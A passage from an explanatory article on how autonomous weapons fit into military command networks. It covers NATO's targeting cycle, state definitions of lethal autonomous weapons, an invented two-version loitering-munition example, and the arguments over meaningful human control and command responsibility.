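# Human control of autonomous weapons inside military command networks

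## What a command network is and what an autonomous weapon does within it

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The simplest kind, the mine, is old. Newer kinds fly, search an area and compare what their sensors detect with a stored description of a target. Armed forces are now connecting such weapons to their command networks, which consist of the people, sensors, links and software that a force uses to gather information, make decisions and give orders. The military abbreviation for such a network is C4ISR, for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

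At least in theory, an autonomous weapon on a command network is less isolated than the lone machine often pictured in public debate. People have chosen the kind of target beforehand, other sensors may be watching the same area, and an order to stop may reach the weapon in flight. Lawyers, officers and campaigners disagree about whether this amounts to human control over what the weapon hits, and some think the network makes control worse. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing what the network does during an attack and at which points people make decisions.

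### One strike, from sensor to weapon

DSIAC, an information centre of the US Department of Defense, defines C4ISR as the systems, procedures, techniques and equipment used to collect, analyse and pass on information, and to turn it into intelligence that someone can act on. This definition covers how the network brings information in, but not how it sends orders out.

Suppose an enemy air-defence radar on a truck switches on during an air campaign. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the alliance's manual for choosing and attacking targets, divides the handling of such a target into seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. The example that follows uses these steps, but its aircraft, drone and afternoon setting are illustrative.

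Finding is done through surveillance, the steady watch over a wide area. A patrol aircraft picks up radar pulses and sends headquarters a detection, which gives the signal's type, direction and time. Computers compare the pulses with a library of known transmitters. An intelligence analyst concludes from the match that the signal probably comes from a radar that guides surface-to-air missiles. Friendly aircraft are due to cross the area that afternoon, so the analyst's cell nominates the radar up the chain of command as a "time-sensitive target", NATO's name for a target that usually warrants immediate attack and that the enemy will try hard to hide.

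To fix the target, an officer sends a drone on reconnaissance to look at one particular place. Specialists combine the drone's pictures with the first detection and calculate coordinates precise enough for a weapon. They also estimate how long the opportunity will last and make a first assessment of the risks. The position then goes forward with a time attached.

Tracking keeps that position up to date. The drone stays overhead and sends video over radio and satellite links, which are the communications part of the abbreviation. If the links fail, the video does not reach the staff. The staff use the video to maintain positive identification, which NATO defines as recognition that gives reasonable certainty that a thing is a valid military objective. Its two components are what the thing does and where it is. The staff also watch nearby civilians come and go.

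Command enters the process at the step NATO calls "target". Staff check the planned attack against the rules of engagement and the limits on collateral damage, meaning unintended casualties and destruction. They also make sure that no friendly aircraft or troops are in the way. Then the officer who holds engagement authority, the delegated power to approve an attack, approves or rejects it. If the officer approves, a weapon receives a tasking order that specifies the target, its coordinates, the intended effect and the limits on the attack.

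Once the order is out, the remaining work is control. During the engage step, the staff keep watching because they have to call off the attack if the object turns out not to be military or if the likely civilian harm becomes excessive. A message to stop the attack must arrive before the weapon does. Afterwards, the staff exploit any opening the strike has created, for instance by sending aircraft through the gap, and assess the result. Analysts use new pictures to judge whether the radar still works and recommend whether to attack again.

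A staff can settle a good deal of this in advance. The top row of NATO's sample table of time-sensitive targets covers a dangerous surface-to-air missile system and gives it immediate priority over everything already planned. The row lists the desired effect (destruction), the level of commander who may approve the attack, the number of the rule of engagement that applies, an authorised level of collateral damage, and the staff branches that contribute to identification. If the missile system threatens the day's air missions, or soon will, the instruction is to attack it with any available asset. In the same table, approval to attack a loaded Scud missile launcher is reserved for the commander of the whole joint force, and approval to attack a hostile state's national leaders goes up to NATO's supreme commander in Europe.

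### The six phases behind the strike

A strike of this kind may be over within the hour. It rests on decisions that started much earlier, in what NATO calls the joint targeting cycle. In plain words, the six phases are these:

1. **Intent, objectives and guidance.** The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political governing body, approves broad sets of targets, such as air-defence forces. The commander states what the force is to achieve and within what limits. The product is a targeting annex to the operation plan.
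2. **Target development.** Analysts study how the enemy's systems work and propose targets. A board with legal advice then validates them. Valid targets go on a joint target list or, if special limits apply, on a restricted list. Protected places and objects, such as hospitals, go on the no-strike list.
3. **Capabilities analysis.** Planners match each target with a suitable means, which need not be a weapon, and estimate the collateral damage.
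4. **Commander's decision.** The commander approves a list of targets in order of priority. This list is a formal order to attack, and the commander divides it among the air, land and sea components.
5. **Mission planning and execution.** The components write detailed orders, such as the air force's tasking order for the day, and carry them out. The seven steps of the radar strike belong here.
6. **Assessment.** Staff compare the results with the aims and recommend what to attack again, what to leave and what to change.

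Although the phases are numbered, in practice they overlap, and staffs move backwards as well as forwards through them. Ekelhof (2018) reports this in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drawing on targeting courses, exercises and talks with more than fifty practitioners. Target development takes the longest. Analysing a single enemy system to find which part to hit so that the whole stops working can take many months. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. Their share of the decisions may be different, but the estimate shows how late in the process the weapon appears.

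A radar on a truck fits this process badly, because it will have moved by the time an order listing its coordinates is ready. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, points out that a force always has two categories of target. The first is particular things that staff have fully worked up, such as enemy vehicle X at location Y. The second is members of a class, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, where the force has chosen the class but still has to locate the individual. Staff normally handle the second category through what NATO calls dynamic targeting, in which they wait for a sensor to detect a target and then rush through identification and approval.

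An autonomous weapon that searches for its target can leave before anyone has found it. Staff approve a target description and a search area, and the weapon then carries out the find, fix, track and engage steps itself. Signals between its sensor and processor replace the messages that used to pass between a patrol aircraft, an analyst, a drone crew and a commander. Human approval therefore has to come before the sequence starts instead of in the middle of it.

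### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains that "without further human action" means that a person activates the weapon and information from its surroundings then triggers the use of force. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, radar emissions or similar properties, and the weapon fires when the measurements fit a generalised target profile. The campaign group Article 36 describes such a profile in *Target profiles* (2020) as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. Although the user knows the profile, they cannot determine in advance exactly what the weapon will strike (ICRC, 2026).

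This definition does not require artificial intelligence, so it includes mines, the automatic guns that protect ships from incoming missiles, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect something to attack. It excludes missiles that steer themselves toward or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. Most weapons that meet the definition today are used under tight limits. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Many stay fixed in one place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC also says these limits are loosening, partly because of offensive loitering munitions.

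A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people, but does not release a weapon. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* treat it as a separate application of AI with its own dangers, chiefly unreliable output and people's overreliance on it. Dorsey, Bo and colleagues report that armed forces are building such systems into several phases of the targeting cycle, including target development, capabilities analysis and the execution of missions. In the radar strike, a program that matched the pulses to a known transmitter and moved the result to the top of the analyst's queue would be a decision-support system. A force can use such programs throughout the targeting cycle without owning an autonomous weapon, and it can use autonomous weapons such as mines without a decision-support system.

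### Orders, intent and the loop

Rules of engagement are one of two kinds of instruction that bind everybody in the network. They are orders that set when, where, against whom and with what force troops or weapons may act. These rules stay within the law of armed conflict, and NATO allows its targeting guidance to be stricter than that law but never looser. A rule might forbid attacks within ten kilometres of a neutral border, even on lawful targets.

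Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. For the radar strike, it might be "Keep the corridor safe for our aircraft until dusk." If the radar has been driven away before the pilot arrives, the pilot can work out from this statement that the job is done, whereas a pilot given only coordinates and the word "destroy" may go looking for the truck. Human staffs also neglect intent. Ekelhof cites a US Air Force warning that people caught up in the daily rhythm of operations can start working through targets without a strategy to guide them.

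Much of the debate uses a different vocabulary, that of the human in, on or out of "the loop", where the loop is the sequence from sensing a target to attacking it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress based on a Pentagon directive, gives these meanings:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that a person has selected.
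- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks by itself, while a person monitors it and can halt it.
- With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks and no further human intervention takes place.

The terms describe who picks the target and have little to do with how sophisticated the machine is. "In the loop" includes fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody steers after launch, because a person chose their targets. The term can mislead because it suggests continuous control. "On the loop" means a person can intervene, but only if the communications link and the time available allow it. Legislators use the words loosely. A US bill of July 2026, as reported in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), would accept "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", as if these were interchangeable. Roorda objects more fundamentally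 that people who describe humans as out of the loop must be defining the loop so narrowly that it leaves out most of the targeting cycle.

Much of the diplomatic argument is about meaningful human control, the demand that people keep enough knowledge, time and power over the use of force for the decisions to be truly theirs. How much is enough remains in dispute.

### An invented example: one radar, two weapons

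This example and its numbers are invented. An air commander wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar. The staff know only that it is somewhere in a 20 km by 20 km area. They launch a loitering munition that has two hours to find and destroy it. The munition comes in two versions, with the same airframe, sensor and warhead.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded before launch | The box, a target profile, a time limit | The same |
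| Received in flight | Nothing | Updates on the radar's position, locations of friendly forces, changes to the no-strike list, an abort order |
| Last moment at which a person can prevent the attack | Launch | The last moment at which an abort order can still arrive and take effect |

The box covers 400 square kilometres, and a truck at 40 km/h can drive across it in half an hour, so what the staff knew at launch is a poor guide to what is in the box ninety minutes later. Suppose that after fifty minutes a medical unit sets up a field hospital beside the radar. The staff add the hospital to the no-strike list, which NATO expects to change as an operation goes on. Version B receives the new entry, but version A does not, and it still attacks as soon as its sensor registers a signal that fits the profile. It would do the same if a friendly unit with the same make of radar drove into the box,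 or if a ceasefire began in the second hour.

Positive identification, which covers what an object does and where it is, also works differently in the two versions. Version A uses the profile as a substitute for what the object does and the edges of the box as a substitute for where it is, and nobody checks either again after launch. In version B, other sensors can narrow down the location, but the weapon itself still relies only on the profile when it attacks. An update that contains a wrong position, or a friendly location that is ten minutes old, can also lead version B into a mistake that version A can't make because it doesn't receive that information.

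According to Roorda, every use of force has a point of no return, after which people can no longer influence its direct effects. For a cruise missile that its operators can reprogram in flight, that point comes when reprogramming stops being feasible. For a platform sent out to find and attack tanks in a given area, it comes at launch, however long the platform then searches. Version A is plainly like the tank-hunting platform. Version B resembles the cruise missile as long as its link works. If the link fails after ten minutes, B passes its point of no return then, and the people in headquarters may not notice.

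A leaves the human out of the loop. B seems to put a human on the loop, but that term requires someone who can monitor the weapon as well as halt it, and all the messages listed for B go to the weapon. B could be designed to send back what its own sensor detects, but the example does not specify this. Without that signal, the person with the abort button has to judge the attack from other sensors' pictures of the same ground, if there are any.

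In the last second, the versions do not differ: B flies by itself, and its own software makes the match that sets off the warhead. But B's behaviour during the two hours depends on sensors and staff many kilometres away, so it is no longer obvious where the weapon ends. The chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, quoted in Sari (2026), describes such a system as weapons together with "functionally integrated technological components", which could mean just the munition or a good part of the network.

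The four kinds of message in the table seem sensible, but they contain less than NATO's sample row for a missile system. That row lists the approving commander, the authorised level of collateral damage and the condition that the missile system threaten the day's flights. B receives none of this. If the air commander cancels the flights, the reason for the attack is gone, but B keeps searching unless somebody thinks to send the abort.

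Several people can affect what B destroys. The officer who approved the launch set the box, the profile and the time limit. An analyst revises the radar's position, a staff officer edits the no-strike list, and a supervisor can send the abort order. They may be in different headquarters, with different information about the situation on the ground. If B hits the field hospital because the new no-strike entry arrived a minute late, it is unclear which of them controlled the weapon.

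## The case that a networked weapon is a subordinate, not a lone killer

One answer to the question of who controlled the munition that hit the field hospital is that the force did. The officer who approved the launch, the analyst, the staff officer and the supervisor each held part of the control, and the munition carried out what they had set up between them. Many officers and military lawyers think this way and so, with variations, do several governments. Written out as an argument, the view has three premises and a conclusion:

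1. An autonomous weapon acts on aims, target descriptions and limits that people have set for it.
2. Those people form a chain of command, in which each person takes orders from a superior and answers to that superior for carrying them out.
3. People who set the aims, targets and limits of an attack control that attack.
4. Therefore control over the weapon lies in the force as a whole, and not only at the trigger.

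Premise 1 is nearly trivial. It is true even of a mine, since somebody chose what triggers it and where to bury it. Premise 2 holds for regular armed forces, though perhaps not for a militia that buys loitering munitions and hands them out. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Someone who sets a mousetrap has fixed its aim, target and limits, but cannot control whether a mouse or something else steps on it. Whether setting limits amounts to control seems to depend on how well the limits fit what happens afterwards.

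### Weapons that nobody commands

Governments that take this view usually start by defining the weapon people fear as one outside any command. They have done so mainly in the talks on autonomous weapons that states have held since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that bans or restricts arms such as blinding lasers.

At the 2016 meeting, France defined a lethal autonomous weapon strictly, according to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016), an essay by a participant. Such a weapon moves, adapts to its surroundings, selects a target and fires without any human validation, and it has no communication or control link with the chain of command. France excluded remotely operated, supervised and merely automatic weapons. It said that weapons meeting its definition did not exist and that armies would not want them, because a commander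 needs to know what is happening and to direct it. A weapon that prevented both would be "militarily useless". The United Kingdom agreed that such weapons might never exist.

China's definition is narrower still. Its 2018 paper to the talks listed five features, and its 2022 working paper, one of the submissions in UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies* (2023), a UN research institute's collection, used them to mark out "unacceptable" weapons:

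- The weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

China counts as acceptable a weapon that may have a high degree of autonomy but that people can suspend at any time.

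In Europe, definitions of a fully autonomous weapon gradually shifted from one with no link to a chain of command to one that can act outside a set framework. France's *Possible consensus recommendations* (2021) described it as a weapon that acts without human supervision or dependence on a command chain. The French defence ministry's Defence Ethics Committee instead defined it as a weapon that can change its own rules of operation, particularly its rules for attacking targets, beyond a set framework of use, and can compute decisions without human commanders assessing the situation. A member of the committee, writing in War on the Rocks, called the narrowness of this definition its most important aspect. In its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems*, the committee was willing to accept "partially" autonomous weapons, which fall outside the definition, on conditions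 that included continuity in the chain of command.

A joint working paper by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) turned this into a two-tier proposal. States would outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and regulate all other lethal weapons with autonomous features. Commanders and operators would have to understand a regulated weapon well enough to predict its behaviour beforehand and explain it afterwards. People would set the types of target and the limits on where and when it could operate, and would approve any substantial change to the mission. The paper also calls for communication links and the ability to deactivate the weapon when necessary, "unless technically not feasible".

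Two years later another group of seven states, again including France, Germany and Norway, spelled out what "completely outside" means. Their text, which France (2024) attached to a submission to the UN Secretary-General, describes the banned weapon as one that can set its own objectives, or can modify its initial programme or mission framework without any human validation.

The two loitering munitions from the radar example show how much a weapon's classification depends on the wording of the definition. Version A receives nothing after launch. On a literal reading of France's 2016 definition, it has lost its communication link with the chain of command and comes close to the feared category. Under the 2024 text it falls well outside that category, because it can't alter its profile, its box or its time limit. It also lacks at least two of China's five features, since it doesn't learn and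 attacks only what fits the profile. A and B are therefore both among the weapons that states may keep, although the staff could have spared the hospital with B but not with A.

The definitions therefore support the argument less than they seem to. Armies give up little when they accept a ban on weapons they don't want, and France's own remark about uselessness suggests that this would be such a ban. A definition can also make premise 2 true of every remaining weapon by putting the others in the banned class, but it can't show that the people in the chain control what the remaining weapons do. The argument needs evidence about what happens before launch to show that.

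### Target selection in a headquarters

Drawing on fieldwork among targeting staffs, Ekelhof describes people selecting targets across several phases of the six-phase targeting cycle, largely in the second, target development. The usual debate instead places the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets in the weapon.

In Ekelhof's example of an oil refinery, political leaders may have approved a broad set of targets that includes the refinery before the targeting cycle begins. Analysts then have to learn what the refinery does for the enemy and which part of it matters. A bomb on the wrong point could start a fire that endangers the population and ruins the plant beyond repair, and the attacker may have to pay to rebuild it. The analysts may conclude that something other than explosives would work better, which requires another kind of expert.

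Other staff then check whether the intelligence is still right, since an insurgent command post inside a hospital may move out within a week, after which local people start to use the building again. Staff next consider questions that no weapon's sensor could settle: whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether it is politically or culturally sensitive, and what happens if the force leaves it alone. Working groups review the target several times. A board with legal and political advisers and national representatives then meets the commander, who approves the target, rejects it or suspends it until better intelligence arrives.

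On this account, people have already discarded most of what a weapon's sensor might have selected by the time it "selects" anything. That supports premise 3, but Ekelhof acknowledges the study's limits. It mainly covers deliberate targeting, where staff have a known object and time to study it. It sets aside the special problems that autonomous technology raises in dynamic targeting, and it leaves out self-defence systems. Yet a weapon that searches for a mobile radar is useful precisely where deliberate targeting fails, because a mobile radar, unlike a refinery, can move.

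The other limit is the capacity to prepare targets. NATO members learned in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State that a force can run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. After that, Ekelhof writes, targeting may turn into a game of Whac-A-Mole. Human selection of targets therefore has the most layers at the start of a campaign and may have few by the second month, when a commander short of analysts would find a weapon that searches for its own targets most attractive.

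Ekelhof does not think the process guarantees control. Each decision in the chain narrows the next person's options, so an early mistake, or a program that chooses what an analyst sees, can leave everyone further down with little choice. New technology may give people better information and more control, or it may lead to an unacceptable loss of control. Ekelhof argues that one has to look at the whole process to find out which.

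Experience with drones suggests that this is right. Ekelhof cites research on US drone operations in Pakistan and Afghanistan by CNA, an American defence research organisation, which found that drones had some desirable qualities, but forces still raised the risk to civilians when they neglected factors in the targeting process other than the aircraft. Human crews flew those drones and fired their missiles, but their control did not make up for poor planning and training.

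Larry Lewis, also of CNA, made this into a general argument in *Redefining Human Control* (2018). Lewis drew on real cases in which forces killed civilians or their own side by mistake while people were making the final decision. He concluded that having a person make that decision is a weak safeguard by itself, and that human control should extend over the wider targeting process, where people have more time and can bring in more information. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second, because mistakes by people at the trigger do not show that people in a planning cell would catch a machine's mistakes.

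The Australian government's paper to the UN talks, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), describes the wider process as a series of layers of control, including legal review, design, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures. No layer has to be perfect, because another may stop an error that it lets through.

How much protection the layers give depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five layers lets through one error in ten. If they fail independently, one error in 100,000 gets past all five. But if all five rely on the same stored target profile, and the profile is wrong, the later layers add nothing, and the figure may be nearer one in ten. Version A's layers share a profile in this way, since engineers test against it, lawyers review it and the launching officer trusts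 it.

### The decision to launch

Unlike Ekelhof, Roorda starts from the law. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and to take feasible precautions. Roorda points out that no rule requires the weapon itself to be able to do these things, though critics of autonomous weapons often infer that it must. An attack's legality depends on its results, whether the weapon's sensors secured a lawful result or the user did by choosing the right place and time. For example, a crude seeker that can barely distinguish a warship from a ferry might be lawful in a stretch of sea with no ferries.

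The burden then falls on what Roorda calls the central decision, the one that takes the attack past its point of no return. The person who makes it has to judge whether the expected effects will stay within the law and the orders. Roorda names five things that this judgement draws on:

1. The situation at the time of the decision.
2. How the weapon will function and what effects it will have.
3. How the situation may change between the decision and the effect.
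4. How accurate the intelligence is.
5. What the law and the orders require.

If the answer is in doubt, the person should postpone, cancel, or change the plan. Changes could include a smaller area, a shorter time, a narrower type of target, more reconnaissance, a cordon to keep people out, or a different weapon.

In the radar example, item 3 is the weak one, because the hospital arrived fifty minutes after launch. The staff could have set a shorter time limit. If the munition searches at a steady rate and needs its full two hours to cover the 400 square kilometres, in fifteen minutes it could cover fifty square kilometres, a box about seven kilometres on each side. A hospital would be far less likely to appear in that smaller area in that time. But the staff would have to narrow the radar's position to an eighth of the original area before launch, and even then a truck at 40 km/h could drive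 ten kilometres in fifteen minutes and leave the box. The extra control therefore requires either more reconnaissance or accepting a good chance of missing the target, and a force capable of that reconnaissance might not have needed a searching weapon.

Roorda also notices that, paradoxically, the better a weapon is at handling complex situations, the less confident a commander may be about how it will behave in them, and the more tightly the commander may restrict it. A commander can understand a simple seeker reasonably well, but a sophisticated one may run on millions of lines of code. Roorda's argument shows that a careful officer can remain in control of an autonomous weapon, but not that officers will be this careful under the pressure of war.

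Roorda concludes that weapons are never truly autonomous unless machines take over the whole targeting process, from setting the goals to deciding when and where to launch. In 2015 Roorda called that idea disturbing and very unrealistic. Armed forces still do not work this way, but software now recommends targets in several phases of the targeting cycle, which makes the idea seem somewhat less unrealistic than it did then.

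### Tracking and tracing

So far, "control" has meant roughly that people decided enough of the important things. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define how much is enough. They adapted a theory of free will which says that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derived two conditions.

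The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its operating environment. The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome can always be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. "System" here includes people and procedures as well as hardware.

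This fits the subordinate view, because neither condition requires a person at the trigger. A patrol aircraft, a staff and a munition can track reasons together even if the munition alone can't. But it is also hard to satisfy. A system that tracked the reason for the attack would stop searching if the air commander cancelled the day's flights. Version A can't stop, and version B stops only if somebody sends the abort. In the hospital case, version A fails the other half of the condition, because a morally relevant fact appeared in the box and A had no way of responding to it.

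Tracing is easier with A, because it leads to one obvious person, the officer who approved the launch knowing that nobody could recall the weapon. With B, several people share the work, and each can truthfully say that someone else was responsible for another part of it. So the network can improve tracking while weakening tracing. Supporters of the subordinate view tend to reply that armies solved this problem long ago by holding commanders responsible for what their subordinates do.

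### Who answers for the strike

The legal form of that idea is command responsibility. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes that forces under their effective command and control commit because the commander failed to control them properly. This applies only if the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crimes or to report them for prosecution.

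Some lawyers would use this doctrine to define meaningful human control. Roughly, a commander has enough control over an autonomous weapon if it would be fair to hold the commander to the same standard for the weapon as for troops. Courts already know this standard, and it discourages commanders from launching weapons they don't understand.

The doctrine fits imperfectly, however, because it presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime. A munition has no intentions, so it can't commit a crime, and nobody can prosecute it. A human subordinate also has a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order. Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (2020), would give machines a limited ability to refuse such orders. Calling the weapon a "subordinate" is an analogy, and courts would have to extend the law to give it legal force.

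Two invented cases show what the extension could achieve. In the first, trials have shown that version A's seeker sometimes mistakes a civilian airport's weather radar for the enemy's radar, and the officer launches even though there is such an airport inside the box. The officer should have known that the munition might strike the airport, but a prosecutor might not need command responsibility, since the officer's own decision to launch was reckless. The doctrine is more useful higher up the chain of command. A general who hears that the munitions have struck two airports and lets the launches continue has had warning and has failed to act.

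In the second case, thorough trials revealed no problems. Over the battlefield, the seeker matches electrical noise from a hospital's damaged generator to its profile, in a way no engineer had seen before. The officer didn't know this could happen and had no reason to know, so under the ordinary standard the officer is not guilty.

Defenders of the view can say that the fault then lies in an earlier decision. The 2022 paper by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden requires "sufficient assurance" that a weapon will act in a foreseeable manner. If the weapon didn't act that way, perhaps somebody should not have certified it. This argument helps when the testing was poor. In the second case the testing was good, and convicting someone anyway would punish them for bad luck, which criminal law generally tries to avoid.

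Roorda replies that such gaps are not unique to autonomous weapons and that the remedy lies in criminal law and in which courts' jurisdiction states accept. Ordinary missiles also go astray, and sometimes nobody is to blame. The state also remains responsible, as the seven-state text attached to France's 2024 submission makes clear, and it can pay compensation even when no individual is guilty.

This is a fair reply, but the comparison with troops still fails at the important point. If a soldier with a clean record suddenly fires on a hospital, the soldier is guilty even if the commander is innocent. If a munition with a clean record does the same and the commander is equally innocent, nobody is guilty. The chain of command provides someone to answer for carelessness, but not for every wrongful death, and the more unpredictable the weapon, the more often nobody will be answerable.

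### Is planning enough?

In *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay for the European Society of International Law, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that human control only at the planning stage is too permissive, because unpredicted changes on the battlefield can upset a weapon's performance after the plan is complete. They add that adversarial tests have shown that systems built with advanced machine learning can make strange and potentially catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily notice and avoid. Planners can't guard against a mistake nobody expected, so someone has to be overseeing the weapon when it happens.

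The simpler worry behind this is that if planning is enough for control, the word "control" rules out almost nothing. Somebody plans nearly every attack, so nearly every weapon would count as under control, including the mine that kills a farmer ten years after the war.

Roorda's test provides a decent reply to the worry about mines because it depends on the effects that a person can reasonably expect. A mine fails the test because nobody can reasonably predict who will walk across a field in ten years, while a munition that searches an empty patch of sea for twenty minutes passes. Planning can therefore rule some weapons out, provided the person deciding takes items 2 and 3 on the list seriously and is free to cancel.

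The point about strange mistakes is harder to answer. Tight limits on area and time reduce the number of things a seeker can mistake for a radar, but over land they rarely reduce it to zero. The European governments seem to accept this, since their second tier adds communication links and deactivation to the planning requirements. They then weaken the addition with the phrase about technical feasibility, which a force would be most likely to invoke for a long-range munition flying through jamming. Their proposal mostly meets the objection if read strictly, but a loose reading would allow version A with only limits on area and time.

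Premise 3 therefore needs a qualification. People who set the aims, targets and limits of an attack control it to the extent that they can foresee what will happen within those limits, or can still intervene if they were wrong. So a weapon with nobody at the trigger is not automatically out of control. But placing a particular weapon under a chain of command doesn't establish that the people in that chain know enough to control it.

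### The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is now drawing such a chart. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It would be the US military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Each service would also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

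*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. The memo, dated 30 November, sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to reach initial operational capability. A new combatant command needs authorising legislation from Congress, but the memo's signatories write that without it the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

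In one sense this is premise 2 on a large scale, with a general at the top, component commands below and new career fields for the people who use the weapons. But the mission in the memo is largely to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned forces, and the near-term milestones that Vincent lists concern guidance to the force, careers, purchasing authority and the choice of a commander. They do not specify who may approve a strike by an autonomous weapon, what that person must know, or who can call it off. The headquarters that equips and trains these forces also may not be the one that directs them in battle.

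Hegseth also wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that troops and engineers can adapt the weapons quickly and make more of the decisions close to the front. This could make tracing easier, because one organisation would answer for both how a weapon works and how units use it. But it could make the central decision harder, because Roorda's officer has to know how the weapon will function, and the officer's training may be out of date if engineers change the software every few weeks.

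## The case that people must control each attack

A general, a planning staff and a team of engineers can all do their jobs properly and still leave nobody in control of a particular strike. People who worry about this want a human to judge each attack, with knowledge of the place and the moment. Some would accept limits that a commander sets before launch, but only very tight ones. The British campaign group Article 36 brought their slogan, "meaningful human control", into the debate in April 2013.

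### How the phrase entered the debate

In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the UK Ministry of Defence imagined an aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of armed conflict. Meanwhile, British ministers were assuring Parliament that weapons would always be under human control.

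In *Killer Robots*, a policy paper on these statements, Article 36 asked what the assurance meant. The group pointed out that nobody imagines launching even a fully autonomous weapon without setting some parameters for its mission, and that this alone is "clearly not sufficient human control". Two months later a minister repeated the assurance in the House of Commons. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), the minister added that a few defensive weapons could run automatically, but offered the reassurance that a person always helped to set the parameters, the same safeguard Article 36 had called insufficient.

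Article 36 had three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was proposed as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The group tied these requirements to individual attacks because one person's judgement can cover only a limited set of circumstances. A single attack may include several target objects, and someone who knows the place can consider them together. But if the weapon then goes on to other attacks, the first judgement doesn't cover them, because each needs its own timely look at the target, the surroundings and the likely harm. Many people who took up the phrase left out the reference to individual attacks. That left the phrase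 ambiguous, and UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* listed its possible meanings as control over weapons, over functions such as selecting targets, or over attacks. A government that plans carefully can endorse control over weapons without accepting any requirement to control individual attacks.

In 2016 the Oxford researcher Heather Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper whose other author was Richard Moyes of Article 36, put the qualification back and filled in the conditions. Roff and Moyes start from two premises that they expect few people to reject. One is that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The other is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control anything.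 They then name four elements of control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that an operator can find out what goals and reasons the system acted on.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting.
- A person starts the weapon while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
- Identifiable people answer for the result.

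Roff and Moyes interpret the third element loosely. Where a machine works faster than people can, they allow another system or process to intervene, and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. They are much stricter about the level of command at which people must exercise control. They say a senior commander's orders cannot make up for missing control at the tactical level, where units carry out particular attacks, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. This is nearly the opposite of Ekelhof's reading, in which people in headquarters do much of the selecting.

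### The legal argument

The campaigners believe that existing law already implies most of this. They rely mainly on Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 57 gives several duties of precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people. The ICRC concludes that commanders and combatants must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine. Roorda also puts the legal burden on the user, and would object to little in the argument so far.

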